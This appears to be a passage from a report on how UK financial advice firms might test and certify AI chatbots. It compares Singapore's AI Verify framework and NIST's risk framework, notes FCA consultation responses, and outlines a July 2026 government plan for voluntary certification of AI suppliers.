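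Singapore's AI Verify Foundation is developing a testing framework and software for standardised technical tests. If two firms ran the same test on their chatbots, they could compare the results, which is difficult when each firm designs its own. However, a general test wouldn't check whether a recommendation suits a client under UK rules, so an advice firm would need to add its own cases. NIST's risk framework helps organisations decide which risks to consider, but NIST does not test their systems for them. A few respondents wanted the FCA to connect its tests with the Singaporean and American work, but the FCA had said in its proposal that it was not seeking to align with frameworks outside its remit.

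A British government plan published in July 2026 would go further than the live tests by setting up a voluntary scheme to certify AI suppliers, according to *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, a summary by the trade body techUK. Qualified assessors would check suppliers against agreed standards, and regulators could accept the certificate as evidence that a firm had done basic checks on its supplier. If 50 advice firms used the same model, one assessment could replace much of the work of 50, which would help small firms most. Each firm would still have to test its own system, and the assessors would need to agree on what a robust model is before they could certify one.
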